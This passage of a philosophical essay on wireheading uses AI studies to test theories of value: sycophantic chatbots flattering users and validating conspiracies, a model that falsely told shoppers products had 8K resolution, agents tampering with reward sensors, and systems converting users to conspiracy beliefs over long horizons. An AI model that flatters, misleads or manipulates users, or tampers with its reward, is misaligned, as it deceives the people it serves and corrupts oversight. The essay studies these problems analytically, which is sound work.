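|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower | 9% higher |
| Imagined dispute, supposedly human or AI author | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower | 15% higher |
| Real dispute, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower | 9% higher |

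Participants also trusted the flattering responses more and were more willing to come back for advice. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had received flattery apologized or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the rest. Participants trusted a response less when they knew it came from an AI than when they thought a person had written it, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

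These results show that people can prefer advice that makes them worse judges of their own behaviour. Some participants called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "honest", so they seem to have approved of it partly because they didn't realise it was flattering them. But the experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral responses as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic, rather than flattery making them less so.

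It is also harder to say that flattery harmed the people who discussed real disputes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that they deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes. Some participants may have been in the right, and refusing to apologize may have been reasonable. Even someone who owes an apology may not be better off for making it.

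### Ratings before and after regret

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is an Anthropic study of real conversations with its chatbot, Claude. It considers people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly looked for conversations that could disempower people. In some, Claude told users that they really were the target of a conspiracy. In others, it called their partners narcissistic or wrote every message they sent to someone they were dating.

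The study used AI classifiers to analyse 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential to distort someone's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300, and severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of some kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8%.

The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users got a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three kinds of disempowerment. When there were signs that the harm had actually happened, ratings were still higher than average if users had adopted false beliefs, but much lower than average if they had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their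 own. Some people who had sent messages written by Claude regretted it immediately, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

The people with regrets could still judge the conversation by their own standards. Those who had come to believe in a conspiracy may have kept their standards too, but they relied on false beliefs when applying them, including that Claude had helped them see the truth, so their approval did not reveal that anything was wrong.

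The low ratings after regret are less informative than they look, because the classifiers used expressions of regret as one sign that harm had occurred. Nobody knows how people would have rated a franker Claude. They also rated whole conversations, so they may have given a thumbs-up because they liked Claude's warmth or patience, in spite of the bad advice.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's preference model favours disempowering responses, as users' raw ratings do. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such responses, generated 32 responses to each, and selected the ones the model scored highest. This made disempowerment neither much more nor much less common, so the model had not simply copied users' bias. Anthropic had trained it to favour honest and harmless responses as well as helpful ones, which may have offset the bias.

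### Liking a chatbot and wanting it

All these ratings came from a single conversation or a few minutes of reading. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people for four weeks and measured liking, wanting and well-being separately. They asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday, and 1,996 had at least one conversation. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from one that acted cold and formal to one that acted warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned each person to a version and, separately, to a topic, which was either their emotional life or British politics.

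After every conversation, participants rated how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. The main measure of wanting was how sad they felt each week when the conversations ended. Before and after the month, they answered standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social connection.

In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because the warm versions had become less engaging and the cold ones more so. Sadness at parting was about 6 points higher with the warm versions and grew slightly faster over the month. People who had used them were also about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. Yet the warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. A company that chose between the versions after one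 conversation would have overestimated how much people would keep liking the warm ones.

Warmth worked only up to a point, even as a way to win approval. People preferred a moderately warm chatbot to the warmest one, and also became more attached to the moderate one.

The researchers sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen:

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
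| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanting fell or failed to develop | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less resemble mild versions of the woman with the thalamic electrode. Chance alone could produce a figure that size, since random changes in two unrelated measures would put about a quarter of people in this group. The comparison between randomly assigned versions is better evidence. About one more person ended up in this group for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and about one more for every 11 when warm versions were combined with emotional conversations.

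Sadness at parting is also an imperfect measure of wanting. People are sad to leave their friends, and in a good relationship the early excitement often fades while attachment deepens. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that participants also felt less understood as the month went on, which one wouldn't expect in a deepening friendship. Much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the chatbot.

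People who discussed their emotions ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. The people who discussed politics also did better than a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one session, while those who discussed their emotions did about the same as that group. The difference may therefore have arisen because discussing politics helped people, rather than because discussing emotions harmed them, though the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the one-session and month-long groups.

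### Judging harm without relying on approval

These chatbots had much weaker effects than the implant or the altered standards in the four futures. The electrode patient stimulated herself all day, whereas Kirk's participants became a few points sadder to say goodbye. Flattery made people more confident that they were right, but it didn't replace their standards of right and wrong. Still, the studies show that approval can rise without any improvement in well-being, and sometimes while people's judgement gets worse, so a high rating is poor evidence that a chatbot has done someone good.

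A hedonist can accept all of this. If warm chatbots are appealing but don't make people feel better over a month, then ratings are a bad measure of feeling, and a hedonist should stop training on them. But the questionnaires that showed this gap would not show a problem with a successful pleasure implant, because someone who had one would presumably report no depression, anxiety or loneliness. Their answers about social connection might be the only sign that anything was missing, and a hedonist would ask why those answers should count.

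The dull life could fail the standard in the Anthropic study, because a procedure that rewrites someone's values makes their later judgements inauthentic. But anyone applying the standard has to know which values are authentically the person's own, and that is what the person's earlier and later selves disagree about. Sharma and colleagues can't give a classifier a list of the right values, because they hold that people must discover their values for themselves. Proposals to train AI for human flourishing, such as Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues' *Positive Alignment* (2026), also need a standard that goes beyond approval.

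In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) doubt that people have a fixed set of preferences for an AI to discover. They argue that people form preferences partly by interacting with things, including AI systems, and that even asking someone what they prefer can change the answer. Kirk's weekly questions about sadness might likewise have made some participants sadder to leave. But people using the warm and cold versions answered the same questions, so the questions alone can't explain why the warm versions produced more sadness.

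## Treating feelings as evidence about values instead of as the values

A defender of feelings can treat a wirehead's bliss as a faulty measurement, like a high rating for a flattering chatbot. On this proposal, good feelings are evidence about a person's values, much as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature of a room. A thermometer held over a candle gives a high reading, but that doesn't show that the room is hot. Similarly, someone with a pleasure implant needn't conclude from their pleasure that their life is excellent.

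The proposal keeps much of what makes hedonism attractive, because people still find out what they value by noticing what they enjoy. But pleasure can mislead them, so the life with the strongest pleasure isn't automatically the best one. A defender has to explain what feelings are evidence of and how to tell when they are misleading.

### A judge, a sensor and a delusion

Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter worked out a version of this idea for artificial agents in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. In their main example, a judge watches a chess program play and awards 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. This is the true reward. The program sees only the observed reward, which is whatever its sensor reports. In symbols:

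> r = d(u′(s))

As before, s is the state of the world, and the delusion function d is any change to the reward before it reaches the program. The true reward, u′(s), now comes from the judge's utility function, which the program doesn't know.

A reward agent chooses the action with the highest expected observed reward:

> V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) r

B(s | a) is the probability the agent gives to ending up in state s if it takes action a, B(r | s) is the probability it gives to observing reward r in that state, and the sum covers every state and reward. A capable enough reward agent fixes its sensor, because it then expects a reward of 1 whatever happens on the board. A utility agent ignores the reward and rates the states themselves:

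> V(a) = Σ B(s | a) u(s)

A utility agent gains nothing by tampering with its sensor. Everitt and Hutter note that a reward agent would enter Nozick's experience machine and a utility agent would not. But somebody has to write down the utility agent's utility function, u, which is hard for a goal as vague as making people happy.

Value reinforcement learning is an attempt to avoid both problems. The agent starts with several candidate utility functions and a degree of belief in each, C(u), and it treats rewards as evidence about which candidate is the judge's. It rates actions by this formula:

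> V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) C(u | s, r) u(s)

C(u | s, r) is the agent's belief in utility function u after observing reward r in state s, so the agent rates each state by the utility functions it will believe in after seeing the reward.

Treating reward as evidence about values doesn't prevent wireheading by itself. An agent that trusts every reward rules out every hypothesis about its values that disagrees with the reward it has just seen. The remaining hypotheses all give the state a value equal to that reward, so the agent values states exactly as a reward maximizer would. In one of Everitt and Hutter's calculations, a chess program of this kind deliberately loses and fixes its reward sensor at 1. It initially assigned a probability of two-thirds to losing being bad, but a reward of 1 after a loss fits only the hypothesis that losing was the aim.

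### A robot with three hypotheses

Suppose a household robot can either help its owner or tamper with its own reward sensor, and it considers three hypotheses about what the owner values:

| Candidate | Starting belief | Utility of helping | Utility of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

Tampering always produces an observed reward of 1. A reward agent expects 0.7 from helping and 1 from tampering, so it tampers. An unconstrained learner tampers too. It can foresee that tampering will lead it to observe a reward of 1. Only the third candidate can explain that observation, so the learner's belief in that candidate will rise from 0.1 to 1, and it will then believe that its owner had always wanted it to tamper.

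Everitt and Hutter solve this by restricting what the agent may do. It may take an action only if every state that could result meets a consistency condition:

> B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r

The left side is the probability of observing r. The right side is the probability that r is the state's true value, which the agent calculates by adding up its beliefs in the candidates that give the state that value. For helping, both sides are 0.7 for a reward of 1 and 0.3 for a reward of 0. For tampering, the agent is certain to observe a reward of 1 but assigns only a 0.1 probability to tampering being worth 1. Because the two sides differ, the constrained learner may not tamper, so it helps.

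| Agent | Value of helping | Value of tampering | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward agent | 0.7 | 1 | Tampers |
| Unconstrained learner | 0.7 | 1 | Tampers |
| Constrained learner | 0.7 | Not permitted | Helps |

To apply the condition, designers only need to be able to query the agent's probabilities. The condition doesn't mention sensors, so they don't need a list of forbidden tricks or a way to tell from the inside of a neural network whether it represents its sensor as intact.

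The main theorem is that, for every permitted action, the learner's formula reduces to this:

> V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

The observed reward has dropped out. The agent rates states by its present beliefs about what is valuable, so it has nothing to gain by changing the reward. The proof starts from Bayes' rule, which gives the agent's belief in u after it sees r:

> C(u | s, r) = C(u) C(r | s, u) / C(r | s)

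After the agent sees reward r in state s, its belief in u becomes C(u)C(r | s, u) / C(r | s), where C(r | s, u) is 1 if u gives the state a value of r and 0 if it doesn't. The agent's expected later belief is the sum of this over all rewards, weighted by B(r | s), the probability of seeing r. The consistency condition makes B(r | s) equal to C(r | s), so the two cancel and leave C(u) times the sum of C(r | s, u). That sum is 1 because u gives each state exactly one value. The expected later belief is therefore C(u), the belief the agent started with, and putting this into the learner's formula gives the theorem.

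The robot can still learn. If it helps and receives 1, it becomes certain of the first candidate. If it receives 0, it rules that candidate out, and its beliefs in the other two rise to two-thirds and one-third. Weighted by the 70% and 30% chances of these outcomes, its beliefs average to the original 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in the fridge. Deciding to open the fridge shouldn't make anyone more confident there is milk inside, but seeing milk should. Tampering is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

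They also ran a small simulation with five situations and four sensor conditions: working, reversed, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. The reward agent always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3, the maximum. The constrained learner worked out its starting beliefs about ten candidates from two states known to be free of tampering. Under most settings, the constraint then limited it to states with a working sensor.

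Even for machines, the guarantee covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to give an agent suitable starting beliefs in general. Because the condition only compares probabilities, it would also let the robot help its owner and replace the sensor with a weighted coin that shows 1 in 70% of cases. Everitt and Hutter assume that an agent with no incentive to tamper won't do so, which seems reasonable, since the robot gains nothing from the coin. The theorem also doesn't stop somebody else from tampering with the agent.

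### When the judge is the faulty part

The delusion function only covers what happens after the judge has responded. Wireheading people changes the judge, and the model cannot represent a judge who responds wrongly, because the judge's response is the true reward by definition.

Suppose the robot gets a third option, giving its owner a pleasure implant. The owner would then sincerely reward it with 1, and the sensor would accurately report 1. Everitt and Hutter require the agent's beliefs to meet the consistency condition wherever the sensor works. Since the robot can predict the owner's response with certainty, it must be certain that the implant has a true utility of 1. The condition therefore permits the operation, and the theorem ranks it above helping, by 1 to 0.7. The theorem solves what Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading, but this case is an example of the hard one.

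A designer could instead count the implant as part of the delusion. The true reward would then be the response the owner would have had without the implant. If the robot thought there was only a 0.1 chance that this response would be favourable, the condition would forbid the operation. Most people would welcome that result, but the designer gets it by deciding in advance that implants corrupt people's judgement. The mathematics would work just as well if the designer put antidepressants or a university education in the same category.

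Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, later defined tampering more carefully. They compare the observed reward with an intended reward, which encourages the task the user had in mind. Users hope the two will match under certain conditions, such as nobody interfering with the feedback that trains the system. An agent tampers if it breaks one of those conditions. They mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to collect more likes. If the algorithm's task was to show people useful content, that would be tampering, even though the likes are real.

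Everitt and colleagues also list Olds's rats and the woman with the thalamic electrode as examples of tampering. But the social media company's task determines which conditions matter, and nobody designed the woman's pleasure to measure how well she was doing at a task. If her pleasure was a faulty reading, there must be something else that it measured wrongly.

### Values as a pattern in a person's rewards

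Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, suggest what feelings might be evidence of. They imagine a television showing a strange object called a squirgle. Computer code generated the video, so there is no squirgle in the world. Viewers can still recognize it from one moment to the next, predict that a shiny spot on it will be there later, and discover a scratch they hadn't noticed. In Wentworth and Lorell's sense, the squirgle is real to the extent that "these are all views of one object" compactly describes the images. Without this concept, the images would be much harder to predict.

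In Wentworth and Lorell's analogy, the reward signals in a person's brain correspond to the screen, and the person's values correspond to the squirgle. If someone's rewards rise in company and fall in solitude for years, "she values company" summarizes that long record in three words. Her values are whichever consistent valuation best summarizes her rewards. They may differ from what she says she wants, what she chooses and what she believes about herself. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this account rests partly on an assumption about the brain. If no consistent valuation summarized a person's rewards well, a sceptic would be right to deny that the person had values.

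The account explains what feelings are evidence of without positing anything mysterious, and it allows people to be wrong about their own values. Someone might think they value power and then feel unexpectedly squeamish about stepping on others to get it. If they realize they would have felt squeamish at any time, only their beliefs about their values have changed. But ageing and pregnancy can alter people's rewards for years, which Wentworth and Lorell count as a change in the values themselves.

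A reader tested this distinction with the example of rats that dislike very salty tastes until they run short of salt, and then like them. The reader found it more natural to say that the rats value a stable body throughout than that they switch from disvaluing salt to valuing it. The reply was that the more compact description is the right one, so the rats' values stayed the same if one lasting value summarizes the rewards better than two successive ones.

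### A drug rush as a broken screen

If the left half of a television screen turns solid blue, viewers assume the television has broken, not that half of the object it was showing has become a blue square, because screens often fail in this way. Wentworth and Lorell think people should treat a drug rush similarly, as a sign that something is interfering with their rewards.

The reasoning is ordinary probability. Suppose someone tries a new activity and thinks there is a 0.3 chance that they value it. They get a strong good feeling from 90% of the activities they value and 10% of those they don't. This time they get the feeling, so their belief rises:

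> (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79

Then they learn that somebody had spiked their drink with a drug that gives everyone a rush, whatever they are doing. They would have had the feeling whether or not they valued the activity, so it is no evidence that they value it, and their belief returns to 0.3. Statisticians call this explaining away, and it can be partial. If the drug worked on only half of the people who took it, the belief would be about 0.43.

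After explaining away, the 400 points of feeling in the implant life from the four futures are no longer a reason to choose that life, but they aren't a reason to refuse it. Someone who first gave a 0.3 probability to constant stimulation being valuable would still give it 0.3 after 40 years of bliss. If the ordinary life comes out ahead, it is because the person's earlier rewards from friends, music and work have not been explained away and still count as evidence.

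But a neuroscientist can also explain why sugar tastes good to almost everyone, just as a pharmacologist can explain a drug rush. If knowing the cause of a pleasure were enough to discount it, a complete science of the brain would discount every pleasure. Wentworth and Lorell therefore need a way to distinguish causes that reveal values from causes that interfere with them. One criterion they mention is duration, since they count lasting physical changes as changes in values. This works for a drug rush that lasts an evening. But a permanent implant lasts at least as long as a pregnancy, so by this test it gives its user new values and then satisfies them.

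Another reader imagined a person whose reward signals have all stopped and who receives a controller for programming new ones. The person could restore their excitement at solving problems and their disgust at eating bugs, or invent responses nobody has ever had. The reader asked whether you can learn anything about the squirgle from a video you made yourself. The reply was that people plan mostly with stored estimates of what things are worth, which would survive for a while. On this view, the person should use those estimates to restore roughly the old rewards, as a messaging company that lost its database might rebuild it from a temporary copy.

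That is sensible advice, but the temporary copy can be trusted only because it came from the old database. The person is relying on the rewards they had before the breakdown, which is another way of judging a change by the values they had before it. According to the same reply, a mind that had never had any rewards would have no reason to prefer one controller setting to another.

### Wei Dai's question

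Wentworth (2025), in *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, offers a test in which people imagine something and notice how "yummy" it feels, meaning how much longing it stirs. His examples include a working mathematical theory of minds, a great night of dancing, and sitting alone on his balcony watching the city. He contrasts values in this sense with goodness, which he describes as whatever messages people spread about what others should value.

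The test measures how people feel when they imagine a future, not how they would feel in it, so it is closer to approval beforehand than to hedonism. By this test, people who shudder at the thought of the implant don't value it. However, the test seems to miss some ordinary values. One commenter sincerely values helping sick friends but feels only annoyance when imagining going to the shops for them. Wentworth could reply that shopping is a means to the friend's recovery, which may be pleasant to imagine. Byrnes, another commenter, thinks the test detects something closer to what people usually call desires.

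Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked Wentworth whether people's values are their feelings or the things in the world that trigger them. Dai pointed out that if values are feelings, people who can modify their brains will be able to trigger them artificially and easily. Wentworth answered that neither is exactly right, but that values are loosely the things in the world and definitely not the feelings. On this view, a mother values her child, and her longing when they are apart is evidence that she does. An implant that gave her the joy of being with the child would not give her what she values.

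Dai also observed that people will eventually be able to choose which things trigger their feelings. Wentworth replied that heroin already makes this possible, and that he would think about future methods the same way. People usually want to avoid such changes, judging by their current values. But he added that "once it's happened there's no particular reason to undo it", at least from the changed person's point of view.

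His answer therefore rules out only some wireheading. It rules out a device that supplies the joy of friendship without any friends, because that gives people nothing they value. It allows a device that makes people long for the device itself, because this changes what they value and then gives them plenty of it. It also allows the dull life if the procedure makes the person long for dull days. The person has good reason to refuse the procedure beforehand, but no reason to reverse it once it is done.

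Wentworth and Lorell's essay treats a drug rush as misleading evidence about a person's values, whereas Wentworth's reply to Dai treats heroin as something that can overwrite those values. Both can be true, since a first dose might mislead while years of use change the values themselves. But neither the essay nor the reply identifies the point at which the rush stops being misleading and starts to reflect what the person values.

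Dai then asked about a sadist who loves torturing animals in a society that condemns it. Wentworth said the sadist might have practical reasons to refrain, such as wanting to keep friends who hate cruelty. He also accepted that if almost all humans enjoyed torturing animals, then by their own values they should torture them. He thinks people resist this conclusion mainly because they want their own values to be universal. Anyone troubled by Vallentyne's example, in which a change in the atmosphere makes everyone approve of torture, will be just as troubled by this conclusion. Wentworth's view treats feelings as evidence of a pattern in those same feelings, so a lasting change in the feelings still changes what is valuable.

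### How people disown an urge

Byrnes disputes the claim that people detect a fault when they dismiss a drug rush. In a comment on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, he points out that some users say their drug is awesome, while others say it has hijacked their reward system. He thinks they differ in a second feeling, their reaction to the thought of themselves pursuing the drug. Enthusiasts find that thought attractive, while the others, perhaps for social reasons, find it unpleasant, so the urge seems to come from outside them.

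Byrnes sets out the theory behind this in *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* (2024), using the example of someone who can't get out of bed. Both the thought "me getting up" and the softness of the pillow attract this person. Because the thought of getting up is about the self, the person says, "I want to get up." The thought of the pillow isn't about the self, so its comfort seems like an outside force holding them back. In Byrnes's view, both are just thoughts that the brain finds motivating. He argues that nobler desires work in much the same way. Cells in the hypothalamus that respond to a hunger hormone push people towards food, and other cells, probably a centimetre or two away, push them towards honesty and justice.

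People can also come to accept an urge as their own after first resisting it. Someone whose allergy pill makes them drowsy may resent the drowsiness at first because they have work to do. An hour later, they may decide that the work can wait and they just want to sleep. The pill is still making them drowsy, but they no longer treat the drowsiness as interference.

The reply to Byrnes was that most of this fits the original account. If a drug and the thought of oneself as a user produce different rewards, people will assign them different values. That is fair, but it means that a person who disowns the rush is comparing one feeling with another, not checking a feeling against an independent fact about their values. Someone who could install a rush could also install pride in being a user, and the user would then have no feeling left by which to recognize the rush as a fault.

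Byrnes's objection doesn't affect the calculation about the spiked drink, since the calculation's result depends on a fact about the drug that people can accept whether they love the drug or hate it. But the calculation works because the drug and the activity are separate, so the drug can explain a feeling that seemed to come from the activity. When the question is whether someone values the drug itself, an enthusiast can accept all of the pharmacology and still say that the rush is what they value.

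Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, proposes that values are concepts that have acquired a good or bad feeling because of past rewards, and that people can go on caring about them after the rewards stop. For example, an addict's wish to quit might be a bad feeling attached to the idea of being a drug user. Sotala concedes that this doesn't fully explain why addicts keep acting against that wish.

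He also proposes a safeguard for AI systems that learn people's values. A system could rewrite someone's brain only if the person would approve of the change under their existing values. When a system is unsure about some other scenario, Sotala suggests that it could predict how much reward the person would get from living in it, and so how much they would come to value it. That method would give the implant life the top score, so excluding it depends on the safeguard, which relies on approval beforehand.

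### An addict and a gay man

One commenter on *Human Values ≠ Goodness* compares two men whose societies despise what they long for. One is addicted to heroin, and imagining more of it feels better to him than imagining anything else. The other is gay. Both try to crush the longing, and both fail. By Wentworth's test, the two cases are the same, because each man values what he longs for and it conflicts with his culture's idea of goodness. The commenter thinks this must be wrong. In their view, the addict is right to think that he doesn't want to want heroin, whereas the gay man is mistaken about what he wants to want.

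This seems the right verdict, but we need a reason to trust one man's self-hatred and not the other's. Explaining away gives part of that reason. Heroin would produce a craving in most people who took enough of it, whatever they valued before, so the addict's craving is weak evidence about his values. The gay man's attraction is stronger evidence than his shame, because it arose without anyone inducing it and has lasted for years, while growing up among hostile people would make many gay men ashamed whatever they valued. The same reasoning applies to Robert Heath's attempt to make B-19 heterosexual. If current from the electrode made B-19 respond to a woman, his response revealed very little about what he valued.

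But upbringing explains many feelings besides shame. One reader of Wentworth and Lorell's essay described a child who learns to enjoy dutiful work because their friends have a puritan work ethic, but who might have loved puzzles after growing up with scientists. Byrnes describes a 12-year-old girl who adores crop tops with giant sweatpants because older teenagers wear them, and who would be insulted to hear that she is only copying. If a social cause discredits the gay man's shame, it might also discredit the girl's taste, the child's diligence and most people's kindness.

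Wentworth would count the girl's taste as her own if the clothes themselves excite her, but not if she is mostly afraid of being disliked. This test counts kindness as a value, at least in people who enjoy being kind, and it discounts the gay man's shame as anxiety. But much of the addict's shame may be anxiety too. Discounting that would leave only his longing for heroin, and the test would no longer distinguish his case from the gay man's.

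Treating the addict's craving as a special kind of fault may also be a mistake. Dill and Holton (2014) argue in *The Addict in Us all* that the psychology of addiction resembles that of ordinary temptation in important respects. If they are right, anyone who dismisses a craving for heroin as evidence about a person's values needs to explain why they accept a craving for cake.

### An implant from birth

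These ways of identifying a faulty reading all rely on another feeling, either from before the change or alongside it. Someone whose implant has been running since birth may have no other feeling to compare. If they feel a 10 every day for 40 years, "10 every day" describes all 14,600 days of their rewards far more compactly than anyone could describe an ordinary person's. One could conclude that this person values everything equally, or that they have no values at all, like a screen that has been solid blue since it left the factory and has never shown a squirgle. Neither conclusion explains why their life would be going badly.

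A slightly different implant is a harder case still for Wentworth and Lorell's view. Suppose it gives a woman intense pleasure whenever she presses a red button, and nothing else has ever given her any pleasure. "She values pressing the button" summarizes her rewards perfectly and predicts them for as long as the implant works, so by Wentworth and Lorell's test, this value is as real as anyone's. They can't object that pleasure evolved for something else, because according to a reply to another commenter, people's values are the ones actually present in their rewards, even if evolution "intended" different ones. By that standard, valuing the button is no more a misuse of the brain than valuing chess or sex with contraception.

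One commenter suggests that people learn early in life which changes in values are legitimate. Adults accept the onset of sexual desire at puberty, for example, but not the onset of a heroin addiction. The commenter thinks that a toddler who suddenly understood reward as an adult does would wirehead, because toddlers haven't yet learned the difference. If so, the woman with the button is in the toddler's position, because she never had the kind of childhood that keeps most adults from wanting such a button.

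Even two people who knew everything about the woman's brain could disagree about whether she has one overwhelming value or a broken reward system. In the same discussion, a defender of the account points out that temperature is a useful concept even though someone who knew the speed of every particle in a gas would still be slightly unsure of its temperature. But that doubt is tiny compared with the doubt about what the woman values.

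Most people would probably pity her for the friends and music she never came to care about. They are comparing her with the person she would have been without the implant, who would have been rewarded by different things. But she never had those rewards, so nothing she has felt is evidence of them. Anyone who judges her life by them is relying on a view about what people should be able to enjoy.

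## Whether a longer time horizon excludes wireheading

One reply to the wireheading objection is that human values are what people want in the long run, while a wire in the brain gives them only what they want at the moment. "What people want in the long run" can mean at least three things: what brings the most good feeling over enough years, what people are glad of when they look back, or what they want their lives as a whole to be like. Only the third meaning excludes a permanent pleasure implant, and only for some people.

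### Counting more years

These are the running totals of feeling for the four futures:

| Future | After 3 years | After 6 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | 18 | 36 | 240 |
| A drug | 30 | 33 | 67 |
| A permanent pleasure implant | 30 | 60 | 400 |
| A dull life, with standards altered to welcome it | 15 | 30 | 200 |

Someone who looks three years ahead and counts only feeling should prefer the drug, at 30 points, to the ordinary life, at 18. The ordinary life overtakes the drug in the sixth year and is 173 points ahead after 40 years. But the implant's lead over the ordinary life grows from 12 points after three years to 160 after 40. Counting more years excludes pleasures that later collapse, as the drug's does, but it doesn't exclude the implant, because its pleasure lasts.

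Even if the implant broke down after 23 years and left its user as miserable as the drug user for the other 17, the user's total would be 247, still above the ordinary life's 240.

A longer horizon can also permit wireheading that a shorter one would exclude. Suppose that recovering from the operation takes two miserable years, each scoring 1. Over three years, life with the implant then totals 12 and the ordinary life 18, but over 40 years the totals are 382 and 240.

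Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, found the same pattern in a mathematical model of AI systems that influence their users. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them but would become a conspiracy theorist if he did. The system's reward at each step is Bob's opinion of what it has just done. Showing him a conspiracy theory earns −100 the first time, when he still objects, and +100 every time after that, while leaving him alone earns 0. A system that plans one step ahead leaves Bob alone. Over two steps, both options total 0, and over three or more, converting him earns the higher total.

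They also prove a more general result about systems that can permanently move a person from one set of standards to another. Suppose the person's average satisfaction could be higher after the move than it could ever be without it. A system that maximizes satisfaction at each moment will then make the move if its horizon is long enough, because an extra g at every step makes up for a one-time loss of c after c/g steps, however large c is. The dull life is an example if we count the approval of the person living it. That person rates each year 10 instead of 7, so a system that looked far enough ahead would perform the procedure even if the first few years after it were terrible.

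Longer horizons help prevent some kinds of influence, such as clickbait. Clickbait gets more clicks today but makes users distrust later recommendations, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it and one that looks further ahead won't. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. Clickbait resembles the drug in the four futures because its harm eventually shows up in users' own clicks. A successful implant causes no harm that would show up this way. Short horizons also prevent some manipulation, since a system that plans only a few steps ahead can't learn a form that takes many. Carroll and colleagues conclude that changing the horizon alone can't remove every incentive to influence people.

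### Ratings given in hindsight

After withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. One way to do this is to ask people for ratings later, when they know how things turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on chatbots that give advice, mainly to shoppers.

A shopper who rates a chatbot at the end of the conversation doesn't yet know whether the product is any good, so the rating depends partly on a prediction. The chatbot gets better ratings if it raises the shopper's expectations. In one case, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and a model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of the three on offer had it, when none did.

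Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and would expose real people to the results of bad advice. Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes instead. After each conversation, a language model predicted what the customer would do and how it would turn out. The rater, also a language model during training, saw this prediction before giving a rating. The simulated outcome didn't depend on what the chatbot had claimed about the product, so exaggerating no longer raised the chatbot's ratings, even if the simulation contained mistakes.

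They then tested two of the resulting chatbots on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, then asked a chatbot about the products and decided whether to buy one. After rating the chatbot, buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Participants then rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers also scored each decision. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying something unsuitable scored −1. Buying something suitable scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

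| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally at first, but once they knew what they had bought, they thought much less of the one trained on immediate ratings. So later ratings seem safer for ordinary advice.

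However, nothing in the experiment changed what the shoppers wanted. The researchers told them what to look for, and someone who needed an 8K television before the purchase still needed one afterwards. The paper's definition of a person's utility makes the same assumption:

> U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ is what the person does then, and r is how good that state and action are for someone with preferences θ. The factor γᵗ gives less weight to later times. Because θ has no subscript t, the same preferences apply at every moment.

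Hindsight helps shoppers by giving them information they lacked, but a wirehead may already have all the relevant information. If we asked for ratings of the four futures after 40 years, the drug user would express regret, so hindsight excludes the drug, just as counting more years does. But the person with the implant would rate it 10 out of 10 and would not want to return it, and the person in the dull life would be equally content. A clinic that trained a chatbot on the ratings of its long-standing implant customers would find that none of them regretted the implant.

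The clinic could instead show the simulated 40 years to people who hadn't had the operation. Most of them would presumably give a low rating. But they would be applying standards that the implant hadn't changed, so the choice of raters, rather than the 40-year horizon, would exclude the implant.

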